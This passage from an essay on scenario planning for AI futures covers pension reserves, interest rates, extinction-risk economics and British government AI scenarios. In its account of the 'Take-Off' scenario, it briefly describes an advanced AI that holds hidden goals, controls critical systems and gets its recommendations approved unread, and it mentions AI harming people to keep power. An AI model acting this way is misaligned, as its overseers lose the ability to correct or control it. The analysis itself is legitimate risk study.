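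The choice of investments could matter too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that takes away their own income. They cannot buy into privately held AI, so they pay extra for the shares they can get. Chen discloses that an AI system wrote everything but the preface, so the paper deserves extra caution, but its central idea is easy to check against the trustees' numbers.

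Suppose the $35 million investment is in AI shares, which would pay $60 million after a benign singularity in which people keep their property, while the $40 million investment would still pay nothing. If the chance of any singularity is 20 per cent, the expected payoff from futures without one is $4 million lower for the AI shares. The possible $60 million payoff outweighs this difference if the chance of this kind of benign singularity is more than about 7 per cent.

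This calculation counts a dollar after the singularity as equal to a dollar without one. If the worker were already immensely rich, an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to her, and the singularity would cancel out of the comparison after all. If machines had taken her job and most of the gains had gone to other people, an extra dollar might be worth more to her than it is today. "Abundance" covers both cases, so the trustees would need at least two benign scenarios to compare the investments.

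### What interest rates reveal

If we leave aside any race for ownership, expecting abundance and expecting extinction can both be reasons to save less. Someone who expects to be rich in twenty years has less reason to go without now, and so does someone who expects to be dead by then. A planner could then act on the two scenarios without knowing which was more likely.

Chow and colleagues used this to ask what financial markets believe about AI. If many people try to save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In the simplest model of the economy,

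r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. The chance of dying before one can spend the money adds to ρ. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and colleagues take as their definition of a successful transformation by AI, gives 31 per cent. If growth stayed at 1 per cent but people saw a 5 per cent risk of extinction every year, the rate would be about 7 per cent.

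Someone facing likely extinction has less reason to save than someone who expects to survive, because each dollar she saves reduces this year's spending for certain but helps her only in the futures where she lives. She might object that she should save as if she will survive, since her savings matter only if she does. This objection repeats the cancellation argument and also leaves out the certain loss of spending now.

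Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain and a dozen other countries to check the link between growth and interest rates. For a larger group of countries, they estimated real rates by subtracting professional forecasts of inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They compared ten-year real rates with forecasts of growth over the same ten years. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the rate on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. In the larger group, real rates were only about 0.2 points higher.

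Chow and colleagues used studies of individuals to examine the effect of mortality. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but these people expected others to outlive them. Chow and colleagues found little research on how a whole population saves when everyone's risk of death changes.

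In the January 2023 online post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The evidence is too weak for the trustees to rely on the first possibility. Expected growth explained at best about a quarter of the variation in rates, and about 1 per cent in the larger group. No country in the data had expected growth near 30 per cent. In the November 2023 version of the paper, Chow and colleagues had not finished their test of whether higher growth expectations cause higher rates.

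The theory also has exceptions, several of which Chow and colleagues describe themselves. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution, which pushes rates down. If people care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI produces a stream of new goods so attractive that even very rich people want more money to buy them. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises a similar problem, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people care mainly about relative spending or keep wanting more money for new goods, expected abundance would leave rates unchanged, while expected extinction would still raise them.

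Who receives the gains may matter even more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later paper by Maresca, which models households that differ from one another. In it, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the interest rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero. His earlier model pointed to higher rates, even though households saved more. High rates would not prove that people were saving less. The economist Cowen suggests that if AI arrived like billions of new workers, businesses might increase their investment by 5 per cent or more of American GDP, and their borrowing would push rates up.

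Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields moved around the release dates of 30 major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. For some bonds, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Good news about AI progress thus coincided with lower rates, whereas the simple theory predicts higher ones.

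In that simple theory, lower yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought abundance and extinction less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Both would be odd reactions to faster progress in AI. A change in the chance of extremes also cannot fully explain the fall, because the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked bonds moved at longer maturities too, and that ratio does not depend on futures in which money is worthless. Investors may instead have expected the gains to go to wealthy people who save a lot, or expected AI to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

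Federal Reserve policymakers are also debating how AI will affect interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). The trustees can't use low rates as proof that no singularity is coming, but they can write scenarios about the rates themselves, which could rise years before a singularity or without one. If long-term real returns rose to 6 per cent, a reserve of about $11,800 would cover the twenty-year pension that costs $75,500 at 2 per cent. But an inflation-linked bond that pays a single sum in forty years would lose nearly four-fifths of its market price. A fund would be safe if it held such bonds until the pensions fell due, but might not be if it had to sell them early.

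### How much to spend on avoiding extinction

Growiec and Prettner consider a larger decision than the trustees' grant. They ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year for ever if AI does not take over. A takeover is permanent and, in their main case, raises growth to 30 per cent a year. The planner gives future wellbeing 3 per cent less weight for each year of delay, and wellbeing is zero after extinction. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

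The result depends mostly on how much extra consumption adds to wellbeing. They use a standard formula in which wellbeing from consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ measures aversion to risk. As θ approaches 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing without limit. If θ is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. Someone whose wellbeing is already close to 1 can gain very little from abundance but would lose nearly everything in an extinction.

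| The most the planner accepts | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | 45 per cent | about 1 in 87,000 |
| If extinction is certain, earliest date | 42 years | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 2 realistic and conclude that the planner should build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. If the risk instead grew with consumption, she should never build it.

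The tiny figure depends heavily on an assumption unrelated to AI. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and the published results fit a starting value of about 47,000. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that implies a minimum of $1 a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the starting value would be 47, and the acceptable risk at a θ of 2 would rise to about 1.2 per cent, a thousand times higher. That is still low compared with many estimates of the danger. Growiec and Prettner report figures of 10 to 25 per cent from heads of AI companies, though other experts' estimates range from zero to nearly 100 per cent.

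They then ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make abundance safe, using a θ of 1, which gives the lower answers. She would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 per cent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.

These are large risks, and the same formula gives much smaller payments for small ones. She would give up about 19 per cent of consumption to remove a 1 per cent risk, 2 per cent to remove a risk of one in a thousand, and 0.002 per cent to remove a risk of one in a million. In this model, a modest probability of extinction can therefore justify heavy spending, but a tiny one justifies little.

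The payments are also easier to bear than they sound, because in the model they begin when AI takes over and the economy starts growing at 30 per cent a year. At that rate, someone who gave up 87.5 per cent of her consumption would return to her starting level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner use US consumption in 2023 to convert the 92 per cent into $17.3 trillion a year. But Americans in 2023 were not about to see their incomes double every few years, so they would presumably have agreed to give up much less.

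Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. Their calculation shows what safety would be worth if money could buy it, but not how much safety an extra dollar buys. If researchers could use only another $1 billion well, spending should rise by only $1 billion, however much people would be willing to pay. The 0.1 percentage point figure for the trustees' grant has the same problem.

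### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The grant looked attractive even when it lowered the risk of extinction by only one in a million. If the trustees counted all the people who might live in the future, they could value avoiding extinction at $10 quadrillion, and the grant would break even if it lowered the risk by one in a billion. They could always justify the grant by imagining a larger future. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you with any amount of happiness you name. However little you believe him, some promise would be large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

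Few people think they should hand it over. That is a reason to doubt any decision method that implies they should, at least when the probabilities are too small for anyone to estimate. Scenario planners also have a practical reason to doubt such a method. If they use it and one scenario has unlimited stakes, the other scenarios no longer affect their choice.

A defender of the grant can reply that extinction from AI is not that kind of possibility. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the scenario as absurd, but the trustees are paying to change the probability, and a single $10 million grant could barely affect it even if the risk is large.

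Planners who ignore any change in risk smaller than, say, one in a million can miss large changes, which are often made up of small ones. If ten thousand funds each made a grant that lowered the risk by one in ten million, together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, but under this rule none of them would make the grant. People wear seat belts even though a single car journey without one is very unlikely to kill them. If they applied the rule to each journey, they would never wear one.

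Another solution is to put a ceiling on how good a future can be, as Growiec and Prettner's formula does when θ is 2. The stranger then can't offer an unlimited reward. A ceiling also weakens the case for gambling on abundance, since extra wealth adds less and less value. Extinction still matters, because people would lose the good lives they already have.

The most useful reply for a planner is to ask whether the act might make things worse. Safety research could make a company confident enough to build something it would otherwise not have built. Suppose a grant has a 75 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points and a 25 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.1 points, as the trustees hoped. If the chances are equal, it achieves nothing on average, whether avoiding extinction is worth $10 billion or $10 quadrillion.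 For very small effects, the trustees may have no idea whether the grant would raise or lower the risk on average, and they can't find out by imagining a larger future.

### Expected value and regret

All these calculations need probabilities that nobody can measure. Planners who distrust them can use regret instead, as Wack did with his phantom scenarios. Under the usual rule, minimax regret, the planner finds the largest regret each option could cause in any of the futures and chooses the option with the smallest maximum.

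For the reserve alone, minimax regret gives a sensible answer. If the trustees build it and a singularity comes, they regret the $10 million they spent. If they don't build it and no singularity comes, they regret the $30 million they could have gained. The rule minimizes the largest possible regret, so they build the reserve. Expected value gives the same answer unless q is above 0.75. With only two options and two futures, minimax regret always picks the option that would have the higher expected value if both futures were equally likely, so the trustees are still implicitly using a probability.

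The two methods give different results for the grant. Suppose the trustees can afford only one project, and avoiding extinction is worth $10 billion. The table shows the regret for each option in millions of dollars.

| Option | No singularity | Singularity that the grant cannot change | Extinction that the grant would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 0 | 9,990 |
| Build the reserve | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
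| Make the grant | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The grant can cause at most $40 million of regret, while the other options could cause about $10 billion. The grant is therefore the best choice under the minimax regret rule.

The trustees need probabilities to compare expected values. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of no singularity and a 0.1 per cent chance of an extinction that the grant would prevent, with the remaining probability assigned to the middle column. The reserve then has an expected gain of $22 million, while the grant only breaks even. For the grant to match the reserve, avoiding extinction would have to be worth $32 billion, not $10 billion. The earlier break-even figure came from comparing the grant with doing nothing, rather than with other uses of the money.

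Minimax regret is far more vulnerable than expected value to the stranger who promises a vast reward in exchange for a wallet, even though it might seem more cautious. Because it ignores probabilities, it would favour the grant in this table even if the chance of the grant preventing extinction were one in a trillion. Expected value at least allows a small probability to offset a large stake.

The rule's result also depends heavily on which futures the trustees put in the table. Without the last column, the largest possible regrets are $30 million for doing nothing, $10 million for the reserve and $40 million for the grant, so the trustees would choose the reserve. Where the $10 million goes therefore depends on whether they consider the last column plausible enough to include. Planners who use computers to compare regret across thousands of futures still have to decide which kinds of future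 to include.

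## How planners decide that an assumption is too extreme

The trustees could not use their regret table to decide whether to include a column for extinction. Planners usually decide whether to include a future by asking whether it is plausible, and many leave out singularities because they consider them implausible.

### Plausible or probable

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, gives an unusually clear definition of "plausible" in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a set of five futures drafted in 2023. A future counted as plausible if the experts the office consulted generally felt that it could happen by 2030. Its parts also had to fit together, and its story had to show how the world got there from the present.

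A planner can check a story for contradictions and missing steps, but she has no similar way to check the experts' feeling about whether it is plausible, and other experts might feel differently. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that published its own AI scenarios in 2025, concedes that judgments of plausibility depend partly on who makes them.

Some people would rather use probabilities, which forecasters can compare with evidence and with one another's estimates. Many decisions also need a probability. The trustees, for example, should build their reserve if the chance of a singularity is below 75 per cent, so hearing that a singularity is plausible doesn't help them much. A future with a 20 per cent chance and one with a 0.1 per cent chance might both count as plausible. Readers who see five scenarios without weights may also treat them as equally likely, giving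 each a 20 per cent chance that nobody has argued for.

The usual reason for not giving a singularity scenario a probability is that there are no past singularities from which to calculate one, so any figure would look more exact than it was. Readers who learned that one scenario had a 60 per cent chance might also plan for that one and ignore the rest, which would turn the set back into a forecast. The Government Office for Science left estimates of likelihood out of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of its earlier scenarios, arguing that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered including likelihoods but left them out because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

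The office's argument is too strong. It rewrote its scenarios largely because AI had advanced so much since 2023, which means new data had changed its own view of what could happen by 2030. A rough probability can also be enough, as it was when the trustees considered their reserve. Planners can therefore write scenarios without probabilities and use rough probability ranges when they compare options.

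Planners who decline to give likelihoods tend to rely on them anyway. One of the main conclusions of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is that futures without disruption from AI are unlikely. The British office used likelihood to decide what to leave out.

### Superintelligence as a wild card

A wild card is an improbable, high-impact event that planners keep outside their main set of scenarios. In 2023, the Government Office for Science defined wild cards as radical outcomes that were possible but not likely by 2030. One was superintelligence, which the office described as the result of an AI system repeatedly improving itself, setting off an intelligence explosion that leads to a system better than all humans at all tasks. Another was people getting AI implants to improve their mental and physical performance.

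The office suggested using wild cards as shocks. A department would write its policy, test it against the five scenarios, and then ask how the policy would fare if a superintelligence appeared. The office noted that experts disputed whether this could happen, especially by 2030, but thought the effects could be so large that the exercise might be worthwhile.

Planners have good reasons to keep a set of scenarios small. Readers can compare only a few, and Wack found that too many unfamiliar ones put them off. Planners who treat a singularity as a wild card at least mention it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did something similar when they charted both abundance and extinction but gave little weight to either.

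But a wild card has no narrative explaining how it came about. The office wrote a full narrative for each of its five scenarios but only one paragraph about superintelligence. A department that uses that paragraph as a shock asks how to cope once superintelligence exists, when it may be too late to do anything. The trustees' safety grant, for example, is useful only if it is made beforehand, and a planner would need an account of the preceding years to see when to make it.

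Some wild cards, such as an asteroid strike, have nothing to do with AI policy, so a planner loses little by adding one to a finished scenario. A superintelligence, however, would grow out of conditions that the office had already described. The office's scale for AI capability ended at an "initial AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence that can improve itself and set its own goals. AGI usually means a system that matches people at most mental tasks. Two of the five scenarios reached the top of the scale. An intelligence explosion would most likely start in a world like those two, so by treating it as a separate shock, the office cut it off from its causes.

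Whether an event counts as a wild card also depends on how far ahead the planner is looking. If the chance of a superintelligence is 1 per cent a year, the chance over the seven years from 2023 to 2030 is about 7 per cent, which most people would call unlikely. Over the forty years before the trustees' worker retires, it is about 33 per cent. Trustees who copied the office's list of wild cards would be using a judgment about 2030 to plan for the 2060s.

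A planner could defend excluding each wild card on a long list and still have a serious chance of missing something large. If she sets aside ten independent events, each with a 5 per cent chance, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will happen.

### How the British office got from 32 futures to five

The office started its 2023 work with 27 uncertainties about AI, which it grouped into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, it described two outcomes that were extreme but still plausible, which gives 32 combinations.

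The office then compared the outcomes in pairs to find any that were implausible together. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, so a few such judgments can eliminate many of them. Thirteen combinations were left, and experts voted on these to help find five that were diverse and interesting. The other eight were dropped even though they had passed the plausibility test.

The office had excluded superintelligence before either stage, when it chose the two ends of the capability scale. No combination can contain an outcome that lies beyond the end of a scale. Anyone who wants to know why a set of scenarios has no singularity should therefore look first at how the planners set their scales. They may have spent weeks arguing over combinations and much less time deciding where each scale should stop.

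The office would have excluded a benign singularity, with great abundance for everyone, even if all its experts had found it plausible. It assumed that the British government would introduce no new policies, so that departments could test their own ideas against the scenarios. Most of the experts thought that AI would not turn out well without new policies, and the office deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

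For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Four of the five scenarios revise old ones. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is new and more hopeful. In it, AI mostly helps workers, and economies boom.

Take-Off is the most extreme of the five scenarios. In it, AI takes over AI research, which sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement. From 2029, the leading systems outperform human experts at almost all mental tasks and compress decades of scientific progress into years. Leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to go faster. The most advanced system has hidden goals its makers never intended. It controls critical systems, and the people nominally in charge approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

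| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Five | Six |
| Top of the capability scale | "Initial AGI" that improves itself and sets its own goals | AI that outperforms experts in nearly all mental abilities |
| Runaway self-improvement | Wild card | Part of the Take-Off scenario |
| AI that exceeds all humans at all tasks | Wild card | Beyond the end of the scale |

Runaway self-improvement moved from the wild cards into the main set in under three years. The office's Take-Off story is still less extreme than the older wild card. It never uses the word "superintelligence", and in it, clinical trials still delay new drugs and a shortage of computing power limits how widely people use AI.

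Growth in Take-Off is more modest than the name suggests. It reaches the levels of the post-war boom, when the British economy grew by roughly 3 per cent a year. If returns followed growth, they would fall within the trustees' original table, which ran from 2 to 4 per cent. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner assumed growth of 30 per cent after AI took over.

The office describes in detail how a singularity might begin but gives only a few paragraphs to what it might lead to, largely because the leading systems overtake human experts in 2029 and the main story ends in 2030. In a shorter outlook to 2040, the office says that growth could reach unprecedented levels. It also says that AI systems might do devastating harm to keep or gain power, and that in the most extreme case this could be an existential threat.

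The Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as given and tested its plans against Take-Off and the two scenarios in which AI roughly matches most people. It extended all three to more extreme conditions, and it interviewed clinicians, regulators and others partly to check that the results were credible. This is some evidence against the claim that clients will not take such futures seriously, though the office does not report whether the department changed any plans as a result.

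By taking advanced AI as given, the department also excluded both scenarios in which progress slows. It can no longer use the exercise to find out what would happen if it reorganised hospitals around AI systems that never arrived. Planners can dismiss slow progress as too extreme just as easily as a take-off, and the mistake could be just as expensive.

### A fast take-off that failed a different test

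The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, which it turned into yes-or-no questions. For example, can AI make AI research at least three times faster? Does anyone know how to make very advanced AI share its developer's goals? Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models? The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers.

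The think tank discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it decided that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI was greatly speeding up AI research. That judgment removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

The judgment is open to question, because one team rejected something close to what another team published. In Open Frontier, one of the British office's 2026 scenarios, AI progress slows, yet the world splits into American and Chinese blocs, cyberwarfare escalates, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. The match isn't exact, because AI still speeds up research to some extent in Open Frontier, and the office describes rivalry in general rather than a race for one decisive advantage.

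The think tank also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, though it says this was not because they were unlikely. It thought policymakers would learn more from futures with misuse, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types, then changed some of the stories in response to experts' comments. For example, the first draft of the arms-race story led to open conflict, but some experts thought rival powers might act more cautiously, so the published version has two endings, a war and a lasting stand-off. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it, which is close to the familiar two-axis grid.

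The original 25 factors included a discontinuous take-off, which the Centre for Future Generations defined as a leading developer going from automating half of AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre dropped this factor because it wanted questions as independent of one another as possible, and it classed this one as "upstream", meaning that it mattered mainly through its effect on something else. A take-off that fast would mostly make it more likely that AI's goals differed from its developer's, and the set already had a question about that. The Centre did not reject the idea as absurd, and its advisers included people who worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed story of a rapid take-off.

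A developer two months ahead of its rivals could finish a month-long take-off before they started, although the think tank counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it leads by a year. Twenty governments could not negotiate an agreement in that month. The speed of a take-off therefore affects the answers to several of the nine questions, as well as how much time anyone has to respond.

Planners who build scenarios by combining factors need factors that can vary independently, because otherwise most combinations make no sense. A singularity would change nearly everything at once, so these planners will tend to drop the factors that distinguish it from other futures, even when they find a singularity plausible.

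The think tank included a take-off with superintelligence among its five scenarios. For each scenario, it estimated how AI would score on seven research tasks, where 1 stands for a strong reference solution. In the take-off, scores rise to about 1.7, the most that the think tank thinks anyone could get by ordinary means, and superintelligence adds about 0.1. From 2029 onwards, the scores are the same in the endings called The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, so a planner who followed only these scores could not tell which of the two was happening.

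### The problem with detailed stories

People who find a singularity story far-fetched often point out how many things have to happen for it to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 35 per cent chance. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 11 per cent.

Readers tend to mistake a more detailed scenario for a more likely one. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high. Its scenario could not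 be more likely than the first, because every future with both events also includes the break in relations. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

Scenario planners add detail to show readers how the present could lead to the future they describe. If readers then judge how likely a scenario is by how convincing it feels, a good writer can make almost anything seem probable. This is one of the better arguments for distinguishing plausibility from probability.

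For Take-Off to happen as written, research has to speed up by 2029, American companies have to merge into a partnership with their government, China has to nationalise its AI industry, and the leading developers have to stop releasing models that anyone can download. The most advanced system has to acquire hidden goals, its operators have to dismiss the warnings, and governments have to give it control of critical systems anyway. The chance that all of this will happen is tiny.

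But Slow Burn, the mildest of the office's five scenarios, is also very unlikely to happen exactly as written. In it, AI progress slows after 2028, AI companies' shares fall in the same year, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. Populist parties campaign against AI, and many young people come to depend on artificial friends. If planners rejected every scenario that relied on a long chain of events, they would have to reject nearly all of them.

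Most steps in a story are also replaceable. If the American companies never merged, a single company could still build the same system, and its operators could still ignore the warnings. Suppose there are thirty detailed routes to a dangerous take-off, each with a 1 per cent chance, and no two can happen together. A dangerous take-off then has a 30 per cent chance, even though the story a planner writes down has only a 1 per cent chance.

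Growiec and Prettner's formula for extinction risk adds the probabilities of two ways AI's goals could go wrong, because only one of them has to happen. A critic who multiplied all four probabilities in the formula, as though both had to happen, would greatly underestimate the risk.

The steps are also often linked. For example, once governments are racing each other, their officials are more likely to dismiss warnings and to hand over control. If the first of ten steps has a 50 per cent chance, and each later step has a 98 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 42 per cent chance. A reader who judged each step separately, and thought 80 per cent reasonable for each, would put the scenario at 11 per cent.

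One story can represent many only if the planner's client should do the same thing in all of them. This is often true for the trustees. If the economy collapses after an AI takes control of critical systems, it makes little difference to them which company built the AI. How the take-off happens matters much more to someone who wants early warning. An official who watched for a merger of American AI companies might miss a take-off that began inside a single company. She would need several stories, or a list of warning signs that didn't depend on any one story.

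The long-chain objection is most useful when a critic names the step she doubts. If she thinks AI can't automate AI research by 2029, for example, she and the planner can argue about the evidence, and the planner can check whether the scenario still works without that step. A critic who finds the scenario absurd but can't name a step she doubts may be reacting to how strange it sounds.

### Does plausibility follow familiarity?

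People may call a future plausible when it resembles something they already know. In 2006, the NASA leaders who thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic had never seen it happen. If planners commonly judge futures this way, they will leave singularities out until machines already do much of what singularity scenarios describe. By then, the scenarios will be less useful.

The two British sets allow a rough test because the same office wrote both with much the same method. The 2023 scenario called AI "Wild West" scored 3 out of 5 for capability. The Government Office for Science says it gave the successor, Open Frontier, a score of 1 because the scenario now represents a slowdown. Even a score of 1 on the new scale means AI will be substantially more capable in 2030 than in 2026.

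The bottom of the old scale has proved the least accurate part. In 2023, the office described the least capable AI it considered plausible for 2030 as a "call and response" system, which answers questions and does little else. By 2026, the office was describing AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with very little human help. The office and its 70 or so experts had meant to cover the whole plausible range, but they set the lower limit too low, and it was out of date four years early.

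This doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause, because the office gained new evidence as well as experience between the two sets. It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading systems could complete about half the time. By the office's account, the length of these tasks rose from about four minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office warns that such tasks are tidier than most work, but such a large increase is still a good reason to change one's mind.

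In 2023, AI had seven years to take off before 2030, but by 2026 it had only four. Without new evidence, a take-off by 2030 should have looked less plausible in the second set of scenarios, yet the office moved it into the main ones. Either the evidence was strong or the experts had become used to the idea, and very likely both.

Benign singularities may seem even more extreme than disasters because they are less familiar. When researchers for the Government Office for Science showed the 2023 scenarios to members of the public, people found the risks easy to imagine but the main opportunities harder to grasp. Most people have seen a machine fail, and many have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has lived in a world where everything is abundant.

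Past predictions also support people who distrust singularity scenarios. In 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. A planner who called Simon's prediction implausible at the time, only because she had never seen such a machine, would have been right about 1985 and about several decades after it. Strange predictions are often wrong, so it is not foolish to treat strangeness as a warning.

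Many of those early forecasters were wrong mainly about the date. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but a computer did not beat the world champion until 1997. A planner who had rejected the event because the date was absurd would also have been wrong, but her mistake would have mattered only if her plans ran to the end of the century.

A wrong date matters less the further ahead a planner has to look. A thirty-year error would make Take-Off useless to a department planning for 2030. But if the trustees expected a take-off in year five and it came in year thirty-five, it would still come before they paid the worker her first pension.

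## How catastrophe planning differs

Planners who find a singularity too extreme to use still write scenarios about nuclear war, pandemics and bank collapses. A nuclear war between great powers would also be enormous and unprecedented, so size and strangeness cannot fully explain why planners leave out a singularity. The methods they use for these other disasters suggest better explanations.

### Kahn's grades of nuclear war

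Kahn called the popular belief that a nuclear war would kill everyone comforting, because it implied that nobody would start one and nobody had to pay for shelters. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) warned that people who assume the worst is inevitable prepare badly, because preparing seems useless. The trustees ignored extinction for much the same reason.

Kahn responded by dividing nuclear war into grades. He started with a particular attack, estimated how many people would die and how long the economy would take to recover, and asked how far shelters and other preparations would change the result. His table of postwar states runs from 2 million American dead and one year of recovery, through 20 million dead and ten years, to 160 million dead and a century. The United States had about 180 million people at the time. According to *Herman Kahn*, a collection of excerpts from his books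 (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn thought the public of the early 1950s had trouble telling 2 million deaths from 100 million.

Nobody had fought a war with hydrogen bombs, so Kahn used the Second World War as a precedent. The Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in that war, and Germany occupied territory that held 40 per cent of Soviet people and industry, but the Soviet Union rebuilt in six years. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, concluded that a nuclear war would be a "limited catastrophe", with limits that might depend sharply on what a country had done beforehand. He had already proposed that Washington spend about $500 million on a first programme of civil defence, so officials had a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

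Ayres (1965), in *Environmental Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the US civil defence office, suggested measuring a disaster by the time people need to recover from it. Someone who loses half a fortune has to double what is left once. Someone who loses 99 per cent has to double it more than six times. If a war destroys a fraction D of the economy, and the survivors rebuild at a steady rate g, recovery takes

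−ln(1 − D)/g

years. With g at 3 per cent, the formula gives these times:

| Share of the economy lost | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 23 |
| 90 per cent | 77 |
| 99 per cent | 154 |
| 99.9 per cent | 230 |
| 100 per cent | never |

A planner can compare any two of the first four rows. If a $1 billion stockpile would reduce the loss from 99 to 90 per cent, it would shorten the recovery by 77 years, and she can ask whether that is worth the money. She can't make this comparison with the last row, because recovery never begins and there is no recovery time to shorten.

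Ayres doubted that real economies recover so smoothly. Survivors keep their skills, repairs cost less than new construction, and people in Europe and Japan worked harder after the war than in normal times. But damage at a few points in a power grid or pipeline network can stop the whole system.

Other researchers disagreed about how much anyone knew about recovery. In *Economic Recovery*, the RAND economist Hirshleifer (1965) found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Another study, *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, reported that years of research had failed to find any single factor that would prevent it. But several factors together might. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, gave the example of Hiroshima, where fires burned out of control because the blast had destroyed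 the fire stations. The office knew of no reliable way to estimate such combinations. It also thought recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves, which is harder to calculate than the number of factories left standing.

In 1983 a group of atmospheric scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Kahn's table left out this "nuclear winter", so his recovery times could have been far too short. His method could still be useful as long as shelters and stockpiles reduced the harm, but his critics doubted that they would.

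### The reasonable worst case

The British government plans for a much wider range of disasters. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

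Officials begin with a specific event, such as a new disease that makes half the population ill. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies challenge the details. Officials then score the event's likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because such threats change faster. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which they call "disease X", scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, meaning a chance of 5 to 25 per cent.

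The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share. A hospital that loses its water supply needs tankers whether the cause was an accident or a cyber attack. The hospital's plan can therefore help to some extent even if nobody foresaw the event.

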